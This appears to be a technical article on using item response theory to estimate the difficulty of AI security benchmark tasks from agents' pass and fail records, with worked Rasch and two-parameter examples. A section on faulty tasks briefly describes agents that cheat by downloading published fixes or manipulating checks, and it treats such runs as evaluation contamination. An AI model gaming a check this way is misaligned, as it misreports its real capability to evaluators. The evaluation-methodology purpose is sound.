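# Estimating the difficulty of security benchmark tasks from model results with item response theory

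## What difficulty means for a security task

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing. The models estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty using only a record of who answered which questions correctly. Over the past decade, researchers have applied them to AI systems and benchmark problems instead of people and questions. Security benchmarks suit these models because a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. A task's difficulty is estimated after systems have attempted it, and a task counts as hard when capable systems tend to fail it.

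A *task* here is one benchmark problem with an automatic check, which psychometricians call an "item". The *results table* records which systems passed which tasks, and in how many attempts.

### Three kinds of task

Capture-the-flag challenges come from hacking competitions. The player looks for a weakness in a deliberately vulnerable program and uses it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 of these challenges from four competitions. One challenge provides the source code of a website whose login asks for one-time passwords, and the address of a running copy. Only the running copy holds the real flag. A submission scores 1 if it matches the flag exactly and 0 otherwise.

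Other tasks start from a known flaw in real software and require the AI system to demonstrate it. The system might receive an old release of an image library and a short description of a memory error, and pass if it produces a file that makes that release crash. Exploitation tasks also require it to gain something through the flaw, such as access to data it should not see. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), 32 of the 60 security tasks concern finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with all the work confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake does no damage.

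In a repair task, the solver has to fix vulnerable code. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, built 250 such tasks by inserting vulnerabilities into real open-source code. They illustrate the problem with a file server in which some functions let a visitor read files outside the shared folder. An attacker needs only one such function, but the defender has to find and fix them all, and can't switch downloads off because the server exists to provide them. A patch in CWE-bench passes only if the known attacks fail and the software's ordinary tests still succeed.

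Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that a captured flag or a crash is itself proof of success. A patch is harder to judge because it can stop one attack but still allow close variants of it. The strictness of the check therefore affects how often systems pass a repair task, and any difficulty estimated from those results partly reflects that strictness.

### Why evaluators need difficulties

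A system's score on a benchmark, say 60%, depends on both the system and the benchmark, and it doesn't show whether the system would pass any particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a mathematics benchmark on which the model DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8%. The average gives no basis for an informed estimate of how the model will do on a single problem, even if we know the problem is very easy or very hard.

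Risk analysts face this problem when they estimate what an AI system could do for an attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) converts a Cybench score into the hardest task that a system can solve. For a system that solved 20 of 42 tasks, about 48%, it orders the tasks by how long the first human team took to solve each one. It then picks the task 48% of the way along the list, which took the first team 45 minutes. The result is correct only if AI systems solve tasks in roughly the same order.

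Task difficulties also show whether a benchmark covers the range it should. If a stretch of the difficulty scale contains no tasks, a model can improve a great deal on problems of that difficulty while its score barely moves. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an improvement is confined to a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring tasks, no statistical test can be relied on to detect it, however many times the evaluator repeats the runs. Evaluators can fix this by writing tasks for the gap, but they need difficulty estimates to locate it. *SecProbe* (2026), a security benchmark for coding systems, tracks a gap measure of this kind as its pool of tasks grows.

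Comparing systems that ran different tasks also requires knowing how difficult those tasks are. Results tables often have gaps because computing budgets are limited and past evaluations are incomplete. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from several benchmarks, including Cybench, and had outcomes for 51% of the possible pairs of model and task. A system that passed half of a hard set may well be stronger than one that passed 80% of an easy set.

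### Difficulty assigned in advance and difficulty inferred from results

An evaluator can assign difficulties before any AI system has attempted the tasks. Cybench uses first-solve time, the time the first human team took to solve the task in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Zhou and colleagues use 18 written rubrics to grade how much a problem demands of abilities such as logical reasoning, each on a scale from 0 to "5 or above". Neither measure changes when a new model comes out.

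Difficulty inferred from a results table measures how hard the tasks were for the AI systems that attempted them, which can differ from how hard people found them. In the competition behind *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 51% of human teams solved one cryptography challenge, compared with 75% of the AI systems. Inferred difficulty also depends on the sample. Zhou and colleagues object that the parameters of item response models are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks were used to fit them.

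### Agents, ability and the logit

To attempt a security task, a language model needs a *scaffold* (many papers say "harness"), the software that gives it tools, memory, prompts and limits. In the scaffold that Zhang and colleagues wrote for Cybench, the model proposes a command, and the scaffold runs it on a Linux machine and returns the output. The memory holds only the initial prompt and the last three responses and outputs. With a longer memory, the same model might pass different tasks.

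For this reason, the respondent in the analysis, equivalent to the person taking an exam, is the *agent*. An agent is a model together with the scaffold, settings and budget it ran with. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested eleven models, each in one of four scaffolds and with one hour per attempt, and they state that the scores reflect model and scaffold together. They also count an attempt as a failure when the model provider's safety filter blocks the request, so an agent can look weak at security because its provider is cautious.

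*Ability* (θ) is an agent's estimated position on the fitted scale, and *difficulty* (b) is a task's estimated position on the same scale. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) describes the fitted difficulty value as apparent difficulty, which may also reflect how strict the check is, how familiar the task is and whether it is feasible. The ability estimate may also reflect the quality of the agent's scaffold and tools.

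The unit of the scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds. An agent with a 75% chance of passing a task passes three times for every failure, so its odds are 3, or about 1.1 logits. A 50% chance is 0 logits, and lower chances give negative values, such as about −1.1 for 25%.

### The Rasch model

The simplest item response model bears the name of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives the chance that an agent of ability θ passes a task of difficulty b as

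P(pass) = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Written in logits, the formula is shorter still: the log-odds of passing equal θ − b. When ability and difficulty are equal, the difference is zero and the agent passes half the time. That is also the definition of b. The difficulty of a task is the ability at which an agent has an even chance.

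Take a task with b = 1.2. Its curve runs through these points:

| Ability of the agent (θ) | θ − b | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 0.2 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 2.2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 3.2 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 4.2 | 3.0 | 95% |

The curve is steepest in the middle. Raising ability from 0.2 to 1.2 logits adds 23 percentage points to the probability of success, but raising it from 3.2 to 4.2 adds only 7. In the Rasch model, every task's curve has the same shape, and a harder task's curve is further to the right. The two-parameter model also lets the steepness vary from task to task.

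Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to their repair results and sorted the eleven agents into three tiers. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts a 77% chance of success for the top tier, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lower tier. In logits, the tiers are about 1.2 above, 0.4 above and 0.3 below the median task. The gaps between adjacent tiers are 16 and 19 percentage points, but each is roughly three quarters of a logit. Sixty-six of the 250 tasks have an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent's predicted chance of success on each of them is below 50%.

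The formula depends only on the difference θ − b. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the average ability to zero. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks with a related model, sets one agent, Kimi K2.7, to zero and uses a scale of ten points per logit. A difficulty of 1.2 from one study therefore cannot be compared with a difficulty of 1.2 from another until both are on a common scale.

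The model also describes each agent with a single number, which fits real agents only roughly. In CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never passed in four attempts, while GPT-6 Astra passed 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Some of this is luck, which the model accounts for by giving a weaker agent some chance of passing a task that a stronger one fails. The rest may come from real differences in what the agents are good at, which a single number can't represent.

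### Equal pass rates, unequal difficulty

The share of failed attempts at a task depends on which AI systems made the attempts, so estimating the task's difficulty requires an item response model as well as the results table.

Two tasks can have the same pass rate but different difficulties if agents of different ability attempted them. Suppose only agents of ability 1.2 attempted task A, only agents of ability −0.3 attempted task B, and each group passed half of its attempts. In the Rasch model, a pass rate of 50% means that difficulty equals ability, so task A has a difficulty of 1.2 and task B a difficulty of −0.3, a gap of 1.5 logits. If the groups swapped tasks, the model predicts that the stronger agents would pass task B 82% of the time and the weaker agents would pass task A 18% of the time.

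This gap is realistic, since it is about the distance between the top and lower tiers in CWE-bench. The situation also arises easily when an evaluator combines an old leaderboard with a new one, because some tasks will have been attempted only by older, weaker models and others only by current models. Sun and colleagues reject average failure rates for this reason. A difficulty estimate has to account for the capability of the models that failed or solved the task.

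The example takes the abilities as given. In practice, they must be estimated from the same results table, using other tasks that both groups attempted. If the groups shared no tasks or agents, we could not use the pass rates to tell a difference in difficulty between tasks A and B from a difference in ability between the groups.

The objection to pass rates is weaker when the table of results is complete. In CWE-bench, every agent attempted every task four times, and the fitted abilities follow the order of the agents' pass rates. The Rasch model also ranks tasks exactly as their pass rates do when the table is complete and the numbers of attempts are equal. The fit changes the spacing between tasks and puts them on the same scale as the agents, but it cannot show that a task with many passes was hard.

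### Where the method comes from

Frederic Lord, an American psychometrician, and Rasch reached the idea separately in the 1950s. In *A Theory of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) showed that the relation between a test score and the underlying ability depends on the difficulties of the questions and the correlations between them. The obituary *Frederic Mather Lord (1912-2000)* calls his 1968 textbook with Melvin Novick the "official beginning of modern item response theory". According to *Georg Rasch (1901-1980)*, Rasch came to his model as a consultant who had to extract information about individuals from intelligence and ability tests for Danish public bodies. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, Rasch (1961) gives a version for intelligence tests in which the odds of a correct answer are the product of a number for the person and a number for the question. Taking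 logarithms turns the product into the difference θ − b. Rasch proved that, with this model, an analyst can estimate the question parameters without knowing the person parameters, by using each person's total of correct answers instead.

Researchers began applying item response theory to machines much later than to people. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, trained 1,000 small neural networks on each of two language tasks. They varied the amount of training data and corrupted some of the labels so that the networks would range from poor to good, then fitted Rasch models to the networks' right and wrong answers. The resulting difficulties agreed only moderately with those estimated from human answers to the same questions, with rank correlations of 0.41 and 0.33, compared with about 0.99 between two halves of the human sample. In 2021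 Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, applied the approach to the public leaderboard of the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0, with 161 systems and 11,873 questions. With only a small sample of the questions, rankings by fitted ability were more reliable than rankings by accuracy. The fit also helped to identify questions whose official answers were wrong. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite this paper for the Rasch model they fitted to security repairs.

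## Collecting the results: agents, attempts and outcomes

Fitting an item response model requires a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task and, in each cell, the number of attempts and passes. Evaluation logs rarely come in that form. Some runs stop at a time limit, agents refuse some requests, some tasks have faulty checks, and some agents differ only in one setting. The analyst must decide how to enter each of these cases in the table, and most of these decisions change the fitted difficulties.

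### Which agents get a row

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a corpus of results from 30 agent benchmarks, treats each pairing of a model with a scaffold as a separate agent. Its Rasch fit, however, includes only the scaffold with the highest pass rate for each model on each benchmark, which makes tasks look easier than they would with typical agents. This effect is probably larger for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark with 192 agents in the corpus, than for Cybench, which has 8, because a model with more entries has more chances of a lucky or well-tuned one. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* used an earlier version of the corpus and kept every configuration as a separate agent, for a total of 497 agents from 216 models and 90 scaffolds.

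Near-copies of an agent cause a different problem. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran twelve configurations of Qwen models. Three were the same 27-billion-parameter model with its weights stored at different numerical precisions, and they passed 18, 17 and 19 of 30 runs. Including all three gives nearly the same agent triple weight, which skews the difficulty estimates towards that model's results. For estimates meant to apply to a broad range of models, it is better to keep only one of the three.

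### What counts as a task and as a pass

The same vulnerability can produce several tasks. *CyberGym* (2025) asks agents to reproduce historical vulnerabilities and offers four levels of help. At level 0, the agent gets only the vulnerable code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 adds a crash report, and level 3 adds the fix. Each level needs its own column, because passing with the fix is weak evidence that an agent could pass with only the code and the description.

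Many checks also produce a score that the analyst must turn into a pass or a fail. In *SecProbe*, a grader awards each repair up to 100 points, and only 100 counts as a pass. The vulnerable programs average 44.5 points before repair, partly because they still work as software. After the agents' repairs, average scores range from 50.87 to 76.43, yet no agent passes more than 28.33% of the tasks. A lower threshold would make every task look easier. It could also change the ranking of the agents, because Kimi K3 has the highest average score in both scaffolds, while GLM-5.3 has the highest pass rate.

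Zhang and colleagues' Cybench results show the same problem on a single task. Stanford's measurement database records these results as the fraction of each task's intermediate steps that a model solved. On a challenge about recovering an encryption key from leaked digits, o1-preview scored 0.75 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.5, so both models pass if the threshold is 0.5 but fail if it is 1.

Krsteski and colleagues rescored stored runs to measure how much such rules can change results. On a legal benchmark with 23 to 194 checks per task, agents passed 0.17% of runs when every check had to succeed and 30.28% when half were enough, a rise in log-odds from −6.4 to −0.8. The order of the agents hardly changed, although there were only five of them. With average ability fixed at zero, a stricter rule therefore mainly raises the estimated difficulty of tasks. The increase is larger for tasks with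 many checks than for tasks with few.

### Counting repeated attempts

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran every agent four times on each task and fitted the counts. If agent *m* makes n attempts at task *j*, their model for the number of passes c is

c ~ Binomial(n, p), with p = σ(θ_m − b_j)

An agent that passes a task on three of four attempts contributes three passes and one failure, and difficulty still refers to a single attempt. The formula treats attempts as independent given the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, which is a simplification.

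Two other rules reduce the attempts to one outcome. A majority rule records a pass if more than half of the attempts succeed, and an any-pass rule records a pass if at least one does. Both distort the scale, as the table shows for one agent on four tasks.

| Chance of passing a single attempt | Majority of three attempts | Any pass in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (−2.2 logits) | 3% (−3.5) | 34% (−0.6) |
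| 30% (−0.8) | 22% (−1.3) | 76% (1.2) |
| 50% (0) | 50% (0) | 94% (2.7) |
| 70% (0.8) | 78% (1.3) | 99% (4.8) |

The any-pass rule makes the hardest of these tasks look 1.6 logits easier and the easiest one 4 logits easier, so the distance between them grows from 3.0 logits to 5.5. The majority rule increases the same distance to 4.8. Shifting every task by the same amount would do no harm, since the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

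The any-pass rule can also reverse the order of two agents. In CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra passes 64.2% of single attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passes 57.6%. But DeepSeek has mixed outcomes on more tasks (92 against 44), and it passes more tasks at least once in four attempts (73.6% against 72.8%).

The analyst should keep the number of attempts as well as the success rate. Sun and colleagues store a success rate for each model and task, from up to 32 attempts. A rate of 50% from 32 attempts is much better evidence than the same rate from two, so the binomial formula gives it more weight. Some sources report only summaries, such as pass@k, from which nobody can recover the number of passes. In *Messier*, 3.1% of the records contain only such summaries.

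Each run should be counted as one attempt, even if the agent submits several candidates during it. García-Carrasco and colleagues recorded 360 runs in which agents submitted 3,501 candidate inputs, almost ten per run. After each trial submission, the agent learned whether the program had crashed and could revise its next candidate. The last submission decided whether the run passed.

### Missing runs, refusals and timeouts

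*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* follows the usual practice of leaving an agent-task pair out of the fit if the agent never ran the task. Counting these pairs as failures would make rarely attempted tasks look hard. Suppose six of ten equally able agents attempt a task and three pass. The observed pass rate is 50%. Counting the four missing agents as failures lowers it to 30% and raises the estimated difficulty by about 0.8 logits.

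A run can safely be left out when the reason it is missing has nothing to do with how the agent would have done. This is true of a power cut, but not of a crash the agent caused. In a preliminary run by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the smallest model entered a loop that filled the disk, and they then capped how much a run could write. Leaving out such crashes would make the tasks that provoke them look easier. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues score the first four *graded* attempts for each agent and task, so ungraded attempts don't affect their fit.

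Refusals, which count as failures in CWE-bench, are harder to code. They distort difficulty estimates mainly when they cluster on particular tasks. If ten agents of equal ability each have a 75% chance of repairing a program when they try, but three of them always refuse that task, the pass rate drops to 52.5% and the fitted difficulty rises by about one logit. The task then looks technically hard because its wording or subject led to refusals. If the same three agents refuse every task, the fit mostly assigns them low ability instead, and the difficulties change much less.

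The alternative is to treat refusals as missing data. The difficulty estimate then reflects only the agents that attempted the task, which brings it closer to technical difficulty. A company choosing an agent to repair its own code may still prefer to count refusals as failures, since a refused repair leaves the flaw in place. Keeping the reason for each failure in the log and fitting the model both ways takes little extra work.

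Whether an attempt times out depends on the time limit as well as the task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues stop each attempt after an hour and grade the code as it stands, so an agent that has finished the repair but is still running tests can pass. Counting every timeout as a failure would make tasks with slow builds or long test suites look harder. García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled CyberGym's usual limit to two hours because one hour disproportionately cut off their slowest models. The time limit is one of the agent's settings, so combining one-hour and two-hour runs of the same model in a single row mixes two different agents.

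### Faulty tasks, recalled fixes and cheating

A faulty check can pass incorrect attempts or fail correct ones. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed version. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined the materials for all 1,507 tasks and judged 338 of them (22.4%) inconsistent. In 205 of these, a flaw that matches the task's description remains in the supposedly fixed version. An agent can therefore follow the description correctly, crash both versions and be marked as failing, which inflates the task's estimated difficulty.

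False passes have the opposite effect. One task concerns a flaw in how the text library HarfBuzz reads a certain table in a font file. The model GLM-5.3 triggered a different flaw, in another part of the library, and passed because the fixed version also repaired that flaw. In a full run of the benchmark, Ding and Wu found that 1,286 of GLM-5.3's inputs passed the official check. They judged that 89 of these hit the wrong flaw and that 10 more lacked sufficient evidence. Excluding these 99 lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%, or by 0.45 in log-odds. A language model made many of these judgments, and Ding and Wu say the verdicts need independent validation.

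Timeouts during the check itself can also affect the outcome. In the run that Ding and Wu analysed, the check counted a program that hung as not having crashed, so an input that crashed the vulnerable version and hung the fixed one would pass.

Repair benchmarks produce false passes too. For *SecProbe*, an expert reviewed 100 patches that had passed the tests and judged 8 incomplete. If such patches are more common on some tasks than on others, those tasks look easier than they are.

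A task can also look hard because it is impossible. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* gives the example of a SWE-bench task whose instructions omitted necessary information. Agents passed it 9% of the time, and its fitted difficulty was 2.58, which gives an agent of average ability a 7% chance of passing. In CWE-bench, no agent passed 20 of the 250 tasks. Those tasks do have solutions, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues accept a task only if the reference patch passes both checks. When a benchmark has no such solutions, the analyst should inspect the tasks that no agent passed before interpreting their estimated difficulty. Broken tasks should be removed from the table, or repaired and given to the agents again.

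Tasks look easier when models have memorised the fixes, and a model may have seen the public patch for a public vulnerability in training. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* discusses a second SWE-bench task as a case of contamination, which agents passed 72% of the time and which had a fitted difficulty of −2.35. For CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues started from projects with known vulnerabilities, inserted new ones, and made sure that the check rejects the published patch, so an agent that only reproduces the old fix fails. Otherwise, the estimated difficulty would partly depend on how many models in the pool had seen the patch.

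An agent cheats when it passes by finding the answer or manipulating the check, for example by downloading the published fix. Counting these runs as passes makes the task look too easy and the agent too strong. Counting them as failures may overcorrect, because an agent that finds a shortcut immediately hasn't shown whether it could solve the task without one. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the attempt again. If that is impossible, treating the run as missing is easier to defend than scoring it, unless the log shows that the agent first tried the task without cheating and failed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues remove one obvious route by blocking all network access except to the model provider.

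These choices can have a large combined effect. In an invented example, ten agents of ability zero each attempt a task four times. Of the 40 attempts, 18 are honest passes, 10 ordinary failures, 6 refusals, 4 timeouts, and 2 passes by cheating.

| Coding rule | Passes / attempts counted | Difficulty in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating passes; refusals and timeouts fail | 20 / 40 | 0.00 |
| Cheating, refusals and timeouts all fail | 18 / 40 | 0.20 |
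| Refusals left out; cheating and timeouts fail | 18 / 34 | −0.12 |
| Refusals and cheating left out; timeouts fail | 18 / 32 | −0.25 |
| Refusals, cheating and timeouts left out | 18 / 28 | −0.59 |

All the estimates come from the same 40 attempts. The highest and lowest are 0.8 logits apart, which is about the gap between adjacent tiers of agents in CWE-bench.

### The available security data

| Results | What the agents do | Agents | Tasks | Outcomes per task |
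|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench | Find and repair flaws | 11 | 250 | 44 |
| SecProbe | Find and repair flaws | 18 | 353 | 18 |
| Cybench, Stanford table | Capture flags | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| NYU CTF Bench, Stanford table | Capture flags | 15 | 400 | 15 |
| CyberGym, Qwen runs | Reproduce known flaws | 12 | 10 | 36 |

CWE-bench and SecProbe, the two security benchmarks with their own published item response theory fits, test the repair of flaws, so their difficulty estimates do not measure how hard the same flaws are to exploit.

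CWE-bench has the most evidence per task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have released the logs and final patches of all 4,400 attempts at 100 of the tasks, so other researchers can recode outcomes and refit the item response model on that subset. They keep the other 150 tasks private. Each language model ran in only one scaffold.

*SecProbe* tests nine models in each of two scaffolds, making 18 agents. The published pass rates are consistent with a single run per task, since the best, 28.33%, corresponds to 100 of 353 tasks. Even one pass through the tasks by all the agents is expensive, at an estimated cost of about $5,000. Language models wrote the tasks, which are synthetic programs with a median length of about 1,000 lines. The first 150 tasks covered a broad range, and four further batches targeted abilities that the existing tasks measured poorly. The difficulty estimates use results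 from only 12 of the agents (six models in both scaffolds). The paper announces no release of outcomes for individual tasks.

The Stanford Cybench table of offensive results is complete but old, with eight models from 2024. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averages 0.257. Stanford AIMS Lab's *NYU CTF Bench* table is larger and would be a more natural starting point for an offensive fit. It records success or failure for 15 leaderboard submissions on 400 challenges. The lab labels the per-task results as released, but its licence note says that the raw and formatted data will stay local until the terms are clear.

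Fits that pool many benchmarks include some attack tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* covers 17 benchmarks and 5,230 tasks, averaging 1.2 attempts per pair of agent and task. Cybench is its only cybersecurity benchmark. In the later *Messier* corpus, Cybench accounts for 15 of 11,891 tasks and 8 of 745 agents, with results taken from BRIDGE. Such fits estimate ability across programming, office work, web browsing and much else, so the difficulty they assign to a Cybench task is how hard it is for agents ranked mainly on other work.

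*Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that results for individual tasks are not public for many major agent benchmarks. For historical vulnerabilities, García-Carrasco and colleagues have released every agent log, submitted input and outcome from their CyberGym runs. The data are detailed enough to apply any of the coding rules above, but they cover only ten tasks and one family of models. On six of the ten tasks, most runs succeeded under every configuration, so only the other four distinguish between the agents. One task also included a prebuilt copy of the target program, which the agent ran directly in 27 of 36 runs. On the other nine tasks, agents could learn whether an input worked only by submitting it.

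## Choosing and fitting the model

Fitting a model means searching for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. The analyst first chooses a formula for the chance of passing, then a search method. With only 8 to 20 agents, the data are usually enough to estimate one number per task and little more, so the simplest formula is often best.

### The likelihood under the Rasch model

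The *likelihood* is the probability of the whole results table, given a set of abilities and difficulties. Suppose agent *m* makes n_mj attempts at task *j* and passes c_mj of them. With the binomial formula that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use for pass counts, the likelihood is a product over all the cells of the table:

L = ∏ C(n_mj, c_mj) × p_mj^c_mj × (1 − p_mj)^(n_mj − c_mj), with p_mj = σ(θ_m − b_j)

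C(n, c) counts the ways to arrange c passes among n attempts. It doesn't depend on the abilities or difficulties, so it doesn't affect the search. A cell with no attempts contributes a factor of 1, so missing runs don't affect it either.

Taking the logarithm and collecting terms gives

log L = Σ θ_m R_m − Σ b_j S_j − Σ n_mj log(1 + e^(θ_m − b_j)) + constant

where R_m is the total number of passes by agent *m* and S_j is the total number of passes on task *j*. Once we know how many attempts each agent made, the outcomes affect the fit only through these totals. Statisticians call such totals *sufficient*. Two tasks with the same attempts and the same number of passes get the same Rasch difficulty, whichever agents did the passing.

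The best value of b_j is the one at which the likelihood stops rising. Setting the slope of log L with respect to b_j to zero gives

S_j = Σ n_mj σ(θ_m − b_j), summed over the agents

The left side is the number of passes observed on the task, and the right side is the expected number under the model. The fitted difficulty is the value that makes the two sides equal.

### One task worked by hand

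Take three agents with abilities of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3, and treat those abilities as known. Each makes four attempts at a task, and they pass 3, 2 and 0 times. The total is 5, so we need the b that solves

4 × [σ(1.2 − b) + σ(0.5 − b) + σ(−0.3 − b)] = 5

No formula gives b directly, but a few rounds of correction find it. Starting from b = 0, the model expects 7.27 passes. That is too many, so the task must be harder than 0. To decide how far to move, we divide the surplus by the *information*, which measures how quickly the expected number of passes changes with b:

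information = 4 Σ p(1 − p)

At b = 0 the information is 2.63, so the correction is 2.27 / 2.63, or about 0.86. One more correction is enough.

| Trial difficulty | Chance for agent at 1.2 | Chance for agent at 0.5 | Chance for agent at −0.3 | Expected passes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 62% | 43% | 7.27 |
| 0.862 | 58% | 41% | 24% | 4.93 |
| 0.836 | 59% | 42% | 24% | 5.00 |

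The estimate is b ≈ 0.84. The information at that value is about 2.68, and the standard error is one over its square root, about 0.61. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 2.0. It would be somewhat wider if we allowed for error in the three ability estimates.

At the fitted difficulty, the expected numbers of passes for the three agents are 2.4, 1.7 and 1.0, compared with the observed 3, 2 and 0. Only the expected and observed totals have to match, so the estimate would still be 0.84 if the results had been reversed, with the strongest agent passing 0 times and the weakest 3 times. The reversed pattern is about 90 times less probable under the model, which is a sign of poor fit but doesn't affect b.

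### Why the order follows the pass rates

In a complete, balanced table, every agent attempts every task the same number of times. The right side of the equation for S_j is then the same function of b for every task, and it falls as b rises, so a task with more passes must have a lower difficulty.

The three agents in the worked example show how the fit spaces the tasks.

| Passes in 12 attempts | Pass rate | Rasch difficulty | Standard error |
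|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 92% | −2.08 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 67% | −0.29 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 42% | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 17% | 2.20 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 8% | 3.01 | 1.06 |

Estimated difficulty rises by 0.37 logits when the number of passes drops from 6 to 5, but by 0.81 when it drops from 2 to 1. A simple calculation approximates even this spacing. Adding the agents' average ability to the log-odds of failing each task gives 0.80 for the task with 5 passes and 2.86 for the task with 1, close to the fitted values. An analyst with a complete table of results could therefore produce a usable Rasch scale in a spreadsheet.

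Agents can make different numbers of attempts. If the strongest agent makes eight attempts at every task and the others make four, every task still has the same expected-passes function, so tasks with fewer total passes still get higher difficulties. This order can change when the attempts differ from task to task. If only the agent with ability 1.2 attempts a task and passes 2 of 4, the task's difficulty is 1.2. This task is harder than the one in the worked example (0.84), even though its pass rate is higher (50% against 42%).

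Many results can be missing without changing the difficulty ranking much, if the gaps are scattered. Liu and colleagues tested this by randomly deleting more results from their half-filled table and refitting a two-parameter model. After they removed half of the observed results, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. After they removed 70%, the correlation was 0.94. Because the deletions were random, the test measures the loss of precision from having fewer results, but not the bias from gaps that are related to the likely outcome.

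### Letting discrimination vary

The two-parameter model gives each task its own slope, the discrimination a:

p_mj = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j))

The likelihood has the same form as before, with this p in place of the Rasch one. A task with a = 2 separates agents just above its difficulty from those just below it more sharply than a task with a = 0.5. When a is close to zero, strong and weak agents pass about equally often, so the task provides almost no information about ability. Each attempt provides a²p(1 − p) of information about ability, so doubling the slope a quadruples the information at θ = b.

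The number of passes is no longer sufficient, because the slope depends on which agents passed. When abilities are known, fitting a task's slope and difficulty requires both the total number of passes and a second total that weights each pass by the agent's ability. The same principle applies to *oREV*, a vocabulary test for children aged 3 to 8, where the sum score captures everything relevant about a child's ability only if the items discriminate about equally.

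Two invented tasks show how this can reverse the order. The agents are the ones in the worked example, with four attempts each.

| Task | Passes by agents at 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3 | Rasch difficulty | Two-parameter difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.7 |
| Y | 3, 1, 0 | 1.22 | 0.86 | 3.6 |

Under the Rasch model, Y is harder because it has fewer passes. Under the two-parameter model, X is slightly harder because an agent needs more ability to have a 50% chance of passing it. The two curves in the two-parameter model cross at an ability just above 0.8. The strongest agent has a 77% chance of passing Y and 54% of passing X, while the weakest has a 2% chance on Y and 29% on X, so which task is harder depends on the agent. In the Rasch model the curves never cross, so a harder task is harder for every agent.

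Some security tasks plausibly have different slopes. If a challenge requires a long chain of dependent steps, every agent below some ability level may fail it, while agents above that level solve it easily. A task that mostly depends on noticing one odd line of code might have a much flatter curve. Such differences are hard to measure with twelve attempts.

### Guessing floors and feasibility ceilings

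Both the Rasch and two-parameter curves run from 0 to 1. A four-parameter model adds a floor g and a ceiling d:

p_mj = g_j + (d_j − g_j) σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j))

Fixing d at 1 gives the three-parameter model common in educational testing. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted the full version to language models' answers on 11 benchmarks. They define the floor as the chance of succeeding without full understanding, and the ceiling as the highest chance of success for even a very capable model.

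A floor makes sense when a respondent chooses from a short list. Children taking the oREV test choose one of four pictures, so the floor is fixed at 0.25. A security quiz with four options per question would need a similar floor, and a benchmark where the only answers are "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" would need one near 0.5.

Tasks that require a flag or an exploit have no list of answers to guess from. The chance of guessing a long random flag is effectively zero, and an exploit task requires an input that works. Repair tasks can also rule out passes that take no work. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues accept a task only if the unmodified code fails, so an agent that does nothing scores zero. When weak agents do pass hard tasks, the likely causes are a predictable flag, a memorised answer or a check that accepts the wrong behaviour. A fitted floor could absorb these passes, but it would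 treat faults in the task as luck, so inspecting the runs is a better use of the analyst's time.

Having no floor also makes each attempt more informative. In the four-parameter model, the information about ability from one attempt is

a²(p − g)²(d − p)² / [(d − g)² p(1 − p)]

With a = 1, g = 0 and d = 1, an attempt at a task whose difficulty equals the agent's ability provides 0.25 units of Fisher information. Raising the floor g to 0.25 reduces this to 0.15, a 40% loss, because some passes are then due to luck.

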